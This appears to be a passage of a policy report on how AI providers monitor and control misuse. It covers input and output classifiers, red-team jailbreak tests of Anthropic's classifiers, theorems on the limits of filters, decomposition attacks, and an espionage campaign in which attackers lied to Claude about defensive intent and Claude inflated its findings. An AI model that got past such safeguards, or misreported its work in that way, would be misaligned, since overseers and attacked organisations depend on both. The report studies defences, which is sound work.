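A whistleblower has since gone outside the company again. i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026) reports that two campaign groups, Ekō and The Rights Forum, used internal Microsoft documents in a complaint to the Dutch privacy regulator on 7 December 2026. The complaint concerns a different Israeli system, Al-Munasseq, a phone app that Palestinians must use to request travel permits. The groups allege that the app collects more personal data than it needs and shares it with Israeli intelligence. According to Joop's *Israëlische apartheids-app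 voor Palestijnen draait op Nederlandse Microsoft-servers*, Amnesty International examined the material and confirmed that important functions of the app run on Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands.

European privacy law lets a regulator demand access to personal data that a company handles, so a regulator could examine files that Microsoft won't open. Israel's Justice Ministry warned of a similar risk in 2022, saying that lawsuits in Europe might force cloud companies to hand over data. But a regulator would have to act before the data is moved. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's regulator about the phone recordings in December 2025, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*. That was four months after the first report, and the recordings had apparently left Microsoft's servers long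 before the complaint.

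## Monitoring what people ask AI models

Microsoft would not open its customer's files, but an AI provider must process every word of a request to answer it. OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude) can therefore check the content of requests, which banks and chip exporters never see.

A provider that can read a user's question still doesn't know why the user is asking, what else they are working on or what they will do with the answer. A locksmith and a burglar can both ask how a door lock works, in the same words. In the model at the start of the report, the visible features *x* now include the text of the question, but the user's purpose, other work and plans stay in *z*.

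### From a classifier to a human reviewer

A provider's quickest checks are classifiers. An input classifier examines a request before the model answers it. An output classifier examines the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Checking both helps because a vague request sometimes gets a dangerously specific answer.

Slower checks cover more of a person's activity. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes tools including AI models that reason about the content, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file with the fingerprints of known illegal images. When one of these tools flags an account or a conversation, trained staff review it in context and look for patterns over time.

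| Check | What it covers | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The request, often with the conversation before it | The provider refuses to answer |
| Output classifier | The answer as the model writes it | The answer stops |
| Account monitoring | Many conversations over days or months | A person reviews the account |
| Human review | Flagged conversations and their context | Nothing, a ban or an investigation |
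| Investigation | The same material and an overall assessment of risk | Sometimes a report to the police |

Suppose a man asks how to find someone's new address, complains a week later about his former partner, and then asks when hospital night shifts usually end. Each message could be innocent, and a classifier that saw only one would have little evidence of a threat, but a reviewer who saw all three would worry. The reviewer would also have read a good deal about the private life of a man who may only want to return some books. OpenAI limits what its reviewers can open, and people can appeal against a ban.

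### When the text is innocent

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that companies expect too much from judging text, because a model usually lacks the information it would need to tell good uses from bad ones. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a deadline is near and that the reader should click to finish some task. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which isn't shown to the model. A model could refuse every email of this kind only by refusing to write emails at all.

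They make the same point about disinformation. Even if a model refused every request to write something false, a propagandist could still ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context later. Research they cite found that true but misleading social media posts did 50 times as much as false ones to increase vaccine hesitancy. The argument also applies to homework, since a model can't tell whether an essay question comes from a curious adult or from a student who should be writing the essay.

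They propose putting most defences where the harm would occur. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. The barrier against car bombs outside the Norwegian government offices would have worked the same way.

One objection is that some content is dangerous or illegal whoever asks for it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for sexual images of children. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation between January and June 2026, or about 700 a day, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. That volume suggests this category is much easier to act on, since a reviewer doesn't need to know what such an image is for.

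Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed nonconsensual sexual images of adults as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person pictured had consented. They still think refusing all nude images can be a reasonable tradeoff, but refusing all emails would not be. This is the threshold rule from the start of the report.

The same reasoning partly answers their argument about biological weapons. They argue that most questions a bioterrorist would ask concern ordinary biology, so a model could be certain of giving no help only by refusing to discuss bioengineering. But a provider can settle for less than certainty, refusing a narrow set of details that very few people need and accepting that it will miss much of the rest. Cullen (2024) takes this middle position in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, arguing that some safeguards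 belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about reviewing accounts afterwards. An analyst can consider hundreds of requests together, spend days on them, and use an attack that has happened as evidence of what the requests were for. In 2024 they complained that companies had published too little to show how well these reviews worked.

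### What classifiers stop and what they refuse

Anthropic has since published figures for classifiers that guard against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Its researchers write rules in plain language, which might allow a recipe for mustard but not for mustard gas, and use an AI model to generate thousands of training examples for the classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of an early version on 10,000 artificial attempts to get forbidden answers. The classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The share of ordinary traffic refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the service took about 24% more computing power.

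Computer-generated attempts are a fairly easy test, because real people change their approach when it fails, so Anthropic also invited the public to try. In February 2025, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on a version with eight levels of forbidden questions, and four of them got through all eight. This result is a much better guide than the 4.4% to what a determined person can do.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that wastes far less computing power on harmless requests. A lightweight check runs on every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computing power. If the first check wrongly flags a harmless exchange, the system does some extra computing but doesn't annoy the customer. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and testers found one serious weakness in 1,700 hours of attacks.

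Almost all ordinary traffic is harmless, so the 0.05% refusal rate is close to the false alarm rate. At that rate, a service with 100 million requests a day (an invented figure) would refuse about 50,000 of them, and most of those refusals would be mistakes because of the base rates discussed earlier. This hardly matters to someone who wants help with a shopping list, but a researcher who works on toxins every day will get far more than an average share of the refusals.

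On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models (its most capable) until its misuse filters improve.

This is consistent with the good results from January, because a filter's failures do more harm as the model behind it becomes more capable. Letting one bad request in 20 through may be tolerable if the answer adds little to a textbook, but may not be if the model can do most of the work itself. In the threshold rule, *L* has grown, so the company should block at a lower probability of harm and accept more false alarms, or find a better filter. A pause is the extreme case of accepting false alarms, because it withholds the new model from everybody who would have used it well. A company can reduce this effect by giving the model only to people whose identity and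 work it has checked.

### What no filter can guarantee

Some of the difficulty is mathematical. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) show that no filter can always judge correctly what a text means, rather than just which words it contains. They assume that the model can follow instructions well enough to express any computer program and that there is no limit on length.

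The reason comes from Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computing. Suppose a filter must decide whether a program will ever delete a file. For simple programs, reading the code is enough. But some programs delete a file only after finishing a calculation, and no method can determine for every program whether its calculation will ever finish. A filter that always answered correctly would provide such a method, so it can't exist.

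The theorem rules out only a perfect filter. A real filter may make mistakes, refuse anything it can't understand and limit the length of answers. Anthropic's figures don't conflict with the theorem, because the company didn't claim perfect accuracy.

Providers want filters that use much less computing power than the model, since a filter that used as much would double the cost of every answer. *Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that for some models, no such filter can reliably tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The proof assumes that certain problems in cryptography are as hard as most experts believe. The paper also gives a result for filters on answers, in a more limited setting.

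The theorem proves that such models exist, but not that Claude or ChatGPT is one, and it concerns an attacker who exploits the gap as well as possible. It is still a good reason to distrust a plan that relies indefinitely on a small, low-compute filter to guard a much stronger model. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model won't suffice and that judgement has to be part of the model itself. Anthropic's newer system moves slightly in that direction, because its low-compute check uses signals from inside the model as it works. The theorem still applies to some extent, but the check has more information than the text alone.

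Another limit of monitoring is that people can cause harm by combining the answers to requests that are each harmless. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that protecting against this depends on knowing which requests belong together.

### Spies who used Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions had succeeded.

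Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in the spying operation, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The operators had to check Claude's claims because it often exaggerated its findings, and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery.

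Companies regularly pay security experts to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. The experts' requests to Claude can look exactly like a spy's, because the difference is whether the system's owner agreed to the attack, which the text doesn't show. The operators lied about who they were and said the work was defensive. Like Breivik's fertilizer supplier, Claude had only the customer's word for this.

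Anthropic says it detected the group because the attack was sustained. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several every second, which is faster than any human expert types. Automated testing by an honest security firm could look similar, so somebody still had to investigate. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It also informed the authorities and, where it thought appropriate, the organisations under attack.

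The monitoring was more useful as a record than as an alarm. It detected the campaign after some of the intrusions had already succeeded, but the stored requests let Anthropic reconstruct what had happened and identify targets, some of which may not have known that anyone had broken in. In the September 11 case, by contrast, the banks had useful records but investigators didn't know which bank to ask.

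Outside experts were sceptical of the report. Several complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses or file fingerprints, that security companies normally share so that others can check a claim and look for the same intruders. Anthropic also didn't explain how it had connected the group to the Chinese state. In the Ars Technica article *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (Goodin, 2025), the security researcher Dan Tentler doubted that attackers were getting so much more out of these models than everyone else. Anthropic weakened its case by first announcing "thousands of requests per second", which it corrected the next day to thousands of requests in all, often several per second.

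The criticism casts much more doubt on the percentage than on the basic story. "Tactical work" has no standard unit, and the estimate comes from Anthropic, which sells AI and recommends it for cyber defence in the same report. Nobody has given a good reason to doubt that the group existed or that it used Claude. But Anthropic holds nearly all the evidence. A court can subpoena a bank's records and compare them with another bank's, whereas outsiders mostly have to take Anthropic's word for what happened on Claude.

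Anthropic afterwards improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began building systems to detect them earlier. It has also reported many more cases. Malpedia's entry for *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) links to a misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026. Malpedia lists 37 of Anthropic's labels for separate groups or cases under that report. The increase could be due to more misuse or better detection, and we can't tell which from a count of labels.

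### The banned account in Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI faced a different problem in June 2025, when it had to judge whether a user who wrote about violence would commit it. Its automated system had flagged the user, who, according to Mother Jones (2026), was describing scenarios involving gun violence. Several employees debated whether to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided against it, and OpenAI closed the account.

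On 10 February 2026 the same user, who was 18, killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. DW reports that the attacker killed two family members at home, then five children and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then died by suicide. Another 27 people were injured, according to the B.C. government (2026).

OpenAI had applied two thresholds to the account. Breaking its rules on violent content was enough for a ban, but reporting the user to the police required an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (quoted in Geist, 2026, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*). A higher bar for the police is sensible in itself, because a mistaken report may bring armed officers to someone's door, while a mistaken ban only takes away their access to a chatbot.

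O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, told the Canadian government that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The word "imminent" was the problem, because people who plan an attack have no particular reason to tell a chatbot the place and date. Under a rule that requires those details, a provider treats their absence as reassuring, although it could never count on seeing them.

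O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible. They now allow for a user who never mentions the target, means or timing, and psychologists and other experts help with hard cases. Under the new rules, she wrote, OpenAI would have reported the account. This admission means the reviewers had seen enough in June 2025 to justify a report, but the company had set its threshold too high. OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked exactly when the criteria changed.

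British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September 2026, asserting that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the shooting, as Owen (2026) reports in *B.C. sues OpenAI*. The police would have had eight months to act, and they can look up things that OpenAI can't, such as earlier calls to a house or guns registered there. But the Norwegian security service had an early warning about Breivik too, and it wasn't enough, although that warning was a 120-kroner purchase, which is much weaker evidence than violent scenarios. The public can't judge how strong the evidence was in this case, because OpenAI has refused to give the province the chat history, according to Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*.

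The ban achieved little. After the police named the attacker, OpenAI discovered a second ChatGPT account that its system for catching repeat offenders had missed. Closing an account without telling anyone is in some ways the worst response, because the provider can no longer monitor the person through that account and nobody else starts monitoring them. According to The Standard's *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting*, lawyers for the victims' families allege that OpenAI tells people with closed accounts how to resume using the service.

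The lawyers also allege that OpenAI kept quiet because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". If that was its reason, it should be taken seriously, because many people write about shootings when they are working on a thriller, fear an attack, or are angry and will calm down. Police who received thousands of such reports would soon start ignoring them.

The first published count suggests a smaller number. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police between July and September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). At that rate it would make a little over 800 a year. The company did not break the referrals down by country or outcome. It also gave no earlier figure for comparison, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. So nobody outside OpenAI can tell what effect the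 new criteria had, or how many of the people referred were dangerous. OpenAI has promised a fuller report in early 2027.

Governments also make relatively few requests for AI companies' user data. In the first half of 2026, they made 146 requests to OpenAI for the content of users' conversations, 620 for other data about users and 28 in emergencies. By comparison, nearly every investigation by the American tax authority's criminal branch involves records from banks.

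### What Canada asked for and what OpenAI changed

Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa two weeks after the shooting and came away disappointed. In early March he asked the company to review every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). This was a good request because the company already had the messages, and reviewing them under the new criteria could find other people the old ones had missed. Solomon believed that OpenAI had agreed, but a spokesperson did not confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

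In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". OpenAI also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban.

On 30 October OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation automatically if someone seemed fixated on hurting other people, and that it might pause the account if this kept happening. ChatGPT will also give less detail about past mass attacks, regardless of who asks or why. Like a blanket ban on nude images, this rule means OpenAI no longer has to guess which users are historians, although it makes ChatGPT somewhat less convenient for them.

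Ending conversations is harder to judge. A teenager with violent thoughts may tell a chatbot what they would tell no one else, and a calm reply that points them towards help could do some good. If the chat ends, the chatbot can no longer offer that help and the provider can no longer see what the teenager is thinking. OpenAI says teenagers will still be able to use ChatGPT to defuse violence or reach a trusted adult. It has not defined the warning signs that will end a chat, and admits it is still working on how to recognise them reliably.

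Canadian law has not settled who decides how AI companies respond to alarming behaviour by users. CIPPIC, a public-interest law clinic in Ottawa, objects that keeping young people off chatbots would not settle what a company should do when it detects such behaviour, whatever the user's age. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has asked for a change to Canada's Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

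Geist, a law professor, prefers more transparency to more reports to the police. His caution is reasonable, because legal penalties for failing to report would push AI companies to report when in doubt, as they did with banks. But a company shouldn't decide alone and in private when to report. OpenAI could publish its criteria, the number of people it reports and how often the police found a real threat, without exposing any conversations.

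### Models that nobody monitors

This monitoring works only when requests reach a provider. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with suitable computers can download them and run the model privately. The developer doesn't receive these users' requests, so it can't classify them, ban the users' accounts or search records of the requests after an attack. It also can't take back copies that people have downloaded. If a user rents the computers, the cloud company may learn how heavily the chips are being used but not what anyone asked.

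Many people use downloadable models through a company that hosts them, and that company can monitor their requests, as OpenAI does. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse, whether or not the model's weights are public. This would cover casual users but not a spy agency running models in its own data centre.

Monitoring can be limited on private models too. Some business customers have contracts under which the provider keeps no copy of their requests. A classifier can still block an answer, but reviewers have no record to examine later.

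How much the gap matters depends on what a downloadable model adds to the tools people already have. Narayanan and Kapoor judged in 2024 that open models added little risk in one part of cybersecurity, automatically finding software flaws, but substantial risk in sexual images made without consent. The espionage campaign is a reason to revisit the cybersecurity judgement, because Anthropic reports that Claude did far more than find flaws. Anthropic noticed the group only because the group had to send its requests to Anthropic. If the group had run an equally capable model on its own machines, the 30 or so targets would have had to detect the intrusions themselves.

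## Fake accounts and verified users of AI models

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using fake accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. Most of the exchanges concerned coding and the use of software tools, which many honest customers also want from Claude.

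The companies were using distillation, which means training one AI model on another's answers. A developer sends a strong model many requests, keeps the replies and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Anthropic objects to competitors doing this to Claude without permission, and doesn't offer Claude commercially in China.

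| Company | Exchanges | Share of the total | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | about 1% | Reasoning and grading |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | about a fifth | Coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | about four-fifths | Coding and tool use |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three but made by far the fewest requests. The number of requests may understate what it gained, because some of them were unusually valuable. It had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, and a developer can use such grades to reward a model for good answers during training. It also asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that could have led to a finished answer.

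Anthropic's post includes no response from the three companies. It describes the evidence against them without publishing it, so outsiders again have to take Anthropic's word for much of the story. Some support comes from OpenAI, which told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Like Anthropic, OpenAI competes with DeepSeek, but it was describing activity on its own systems.

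### A pattern across thousands of accounts

The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each. A programmer who uses Claude every day could easily reach that number in a few months, so a typical account may not have stood out by volume.

The text of the requests also revealed little. Anthropic's example, which resembles the real requests, tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. An analyst at a supermarket chain could have written that prompt. It became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns. MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

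In the model from the start of the report, Anthropic enlarged *x* by comparing requests with each other. Suppose that one honest account in 1,000 (an invented figure) uses a particular template in a given week. One account using it would not be suspicious, but 200 accounts that share a payment card and all use it are almost certainly connected.

The connection can still be innocent. A company might give 200 employees the same template and pay for them with one card, or an app might add the same instructions to every customer's request. But an honest company has little reason to pose as hundreds of unrelated customers. Anthropic also used metadata, the technical details that accompany a request, to trace accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, and matched other metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the activity with the company's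 public product plans.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign early, before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but closing an account doesn't recover the answers it has already received. Anthropic now shares warning signs with other AI companies, cloud companies and the authorities. It is also trying to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. This will be difficult because answers that explain something well to a person are often good training data too.

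Anthropic also argues that distillation makes Chinese progress look more independent than it is, so people wrongly conclude that chip export controls have failed. It adds that a company still needs advanced chips to distil on a large scale. The argument is reasonable, but the exchange counts don't show how much of any company's progress came from Claude.

### What verified users can unlock

Fake accounts work because a provider does not know who its customers are. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began giving some customers more freedom if they prove their identity. Most of these customers work in cybersecurity, where the ability to find a software flaw can help someone fix it or exploit it. For this reason, the models that Anthropic offers to everyone "block most cyber work", according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

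OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added higher tiers, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports. The programme is now called Daybreak. Individuals must pass a government ID check and know-your-customer (KYC) checks like those banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Applicants must also describe their professional use of the models.

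OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers of Daybreak. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around OpenAI's general models for defensive work such as reviewing code or investigating an attack. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less and do better at some specialised security tasks.

OpenAI tested them on advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. The general model complied with 1.5% of the requests, and with only 2.0% without the outside filters, because it refused nearly all the rest itself. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0%. For these requests, then, most of the protection came from how OpenAI had trained the general model.

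One request was for a program that gets past a Mac's password protection and reads the browser's saved cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites. A security tester could use it to show a client how exposed its computers are, and a thief could use it to get into someone's email. The general model refused, but GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. OpenAI relies on customer checks to keep thieves from using that model.

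Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October. The table draws on its help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Who can apply | What Anthropic checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, or business registration; a description of the work | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws |
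| Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | The same, plus evidence of the team's experience | Authorised attacks on computer systems and tools for them |
| Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems; a joint review with the US government | Tests of systems such as power grids and flight software |

Both companies still monitor verified users. Anthropic normally stores their requests and has people review those that its classifiers flag, although some organisations are exempt from storage. Extortion, attacks that flood a site with traffic, and "any request with stated malicious intent" remain forbidden in every tier. A criminal can avoid the last ban by not stating the intent.

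People can review only a small part of this activity. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO alone has used up to 300 billion tokens, or fragments of text, in a month.

By early September 2026, thousands of people at 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). Anthropic's help page gives no total for its own programme. An expansion brought Project Glasswing, Anthropic's earlier programme for those securing critical software, to about 200 organisations, according to Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations*. These organisations are moving into the Specialized tier.

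*Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July. The flaws still have to be fixed, but a provider that refused every request a criminal might also make would prevent useful work on this scale.

In biology, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply to use its general models for legitimate research, explaining who they are and what they plan to do. OpenAI also offers eligible organisations a specialised life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind. Its *Rosalind Biodefense Program* provides free use of that model for work such as detecting outbreaks and developing medical countermeasures. There seems to be no public count of users for any of these biology programmes.

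Anthropic's cyber programme keeps biology safeguards on in every tier, so a team that passes the strictest check so that it can test power grids gets no extra help with pathogens. This makes sense, because experience in attacking computers doesn't show whether someone should be working with pathogens.

### What a verified identity adds

Verification makes it easier to link requests, and Sun and colleagues proved that linking is necessary for catching harm split into innocent-looking pieces. A provider can examine months of one verified person's requests together, although two people can still divide a task between them. Verification also makes sanctions against users more effective. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI closed the first, and a check against government ID would make a second account harder to get.

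A verified profession also changes the probability that a request is harmful. Suppose 2% of unverified people who ask for a working attack tool mean harm, compared with 0.02% of verified testers (both figures are invented). At the 0.1% blocking threshold from the example at the start of the report, the provider should refuse the first group and help the second, even if both use the same words.

That difference will shrink if wrongdoers decide that verification is worth the trouble. Anthropic asks small testing firms for a business registration at least a year old. Breivik founded his farm about two years before he ordered the fertilizer, so he would have met that requirement. Anthropic also requires two certified testers and a redacted contract, test report or client reference. A lone criminal would find this hard to arrange, but an intelligence service could set up a real company that did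 honest work for most of its clients.

Even a real tester may attack a system without permission. Anthropic asks in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but it can't see from a request whether the approval exists. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the identity and use checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

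A verified account is also worth stealing, because the thief gains the trust given to its owner. Since September, OpenAI has required individual members to log in with a physical security key, so a stolen password is not enough. Anthropic is phasing out long-lived access keys for programs and will require phishing-resistant login methods in all tiers from 15 December. These measures work well against someone who steals a password remotely, but do little against a dishonest employee who already has permission to log in.

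Verifying a user's identity does not prevent problems that the model itself causes. OpenAI warns that models with fewer safeguards bring risks from both misuse and misalignment (where a model may act against its user's wishes). An honest tester could set an AI agent to work on one company's system and find that it had moved on to another company's. OpenAI recommends keeping such agents in isolated environments and reviewing risky actions before they happen.

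### What honest researchers lose

Anthropic said of its programme in July that it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly". It also expected to block some legitimate work by people it had approved, according to its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. It offered an appeal form, and applicants can now reapply after seven days. Neither company appears to publish how often it refuses honest applicants.

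OpenAI has given some idea of how often approved users could be refused. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the predecessor of its current specialised model, completed only 57.3% of the requests in the test described above, and security researchers complained that it kept refusing their requests. The newer model completed 95.0%, an increase that was partly a response to those complaints. Reducing false alarms for approved users also gives more help to anyone who passed the vetting dishonestly.

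Small teams have fewer options. An independent researcher, however skilled, can join Anthropic's Defense tier but not its Red Team tier. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, but heavy demand has slowed Red Team decisions. A two-week wait is inconvenient for a planned test and far too long for a company already under attack. While Red Team applicants wait, Anthropic gives them access to the Defense tier if they qualify.

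Foreign teams can lose access because of decisions that have nothing to do with their conduct. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5, its most capable model for cybersecurity, over national security risks. Two weeks later it let Anthropic restore the model to more than 100 "trusted" American organisations, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). This first permission excluded foreign organisations, though a hospital in Canada may need the same protection as one in Ohio.

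Anthropic's own rules also consider location. An October version of its help page, also titled *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), lists as factors a country's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access. The concern is reasonable, since an honest researcher may be unable to refuse a government order. But the researcher can remove that risk only by moving to another country. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to admit more organisations, both there and abroad.

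Verified users also give up anonymity. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes them as accepting closer surveillance in exchange for models without the usual filters. Someone who studies spyware used by their own government may have good reasons not to send a passport and selfie to an American company. Stored requests are also a risk, because a tester's conversations may describe weaknesses that a client hasn't fixed yet, and a thief could use them to plan an attack. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep this data in cloud storage they control.

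### Who decides which defenders to trust

Security companies compete partly on their tools, so an AI provider that gives one company access and refuses another can affect which of them wins customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to an early Mythos model. Axios also noted that selective access lets the AI companies make money from dangerous abilities while keeping some control over them.

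The two companies also differ on which organisations call for caution. OpenAI lists defence and law enforcement organisations among Daybreak's users. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they may pass the abilities on or use them for something else. Both positions are defensible, but a firm that writes software for the police could be trusted as a defender by OpenAI and still have its application doubted by Anthropic.

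Anthropic has a commercial interest in some of these decisions too. It sells a security scanner, Claude Security, and decides which other firms may build security products on its most capable models. It reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7 uses almost the same phrase. An outside appeal body could make Anthropic's decisions easier to trust, but the company's help page mentions only reapplying to Anthropic.

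OpenAI responds to the charge of gatekeeping by relying on objective identity checks instead of arbitrary choices, according to *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders*, a summary of its April announcement. These checks can establish who someone is, but deciding whether their work is legitimate still takes judgement, especially in the higher tiers.

Both companies also subsidise defenders who might otherwise be left out. In September OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, with priority for water systems, local governments, small banks and similar organisations. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Recipients still need approval to use the models' restricted abilities.

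Anthropic can do less vetting if it controls what customers receive. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude Security can use Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code and return a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer can't ask Mythos to write an attack, so Anthropic needs to know less about the customer. But a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker, and the scanner is meant only for code that the customer owns.
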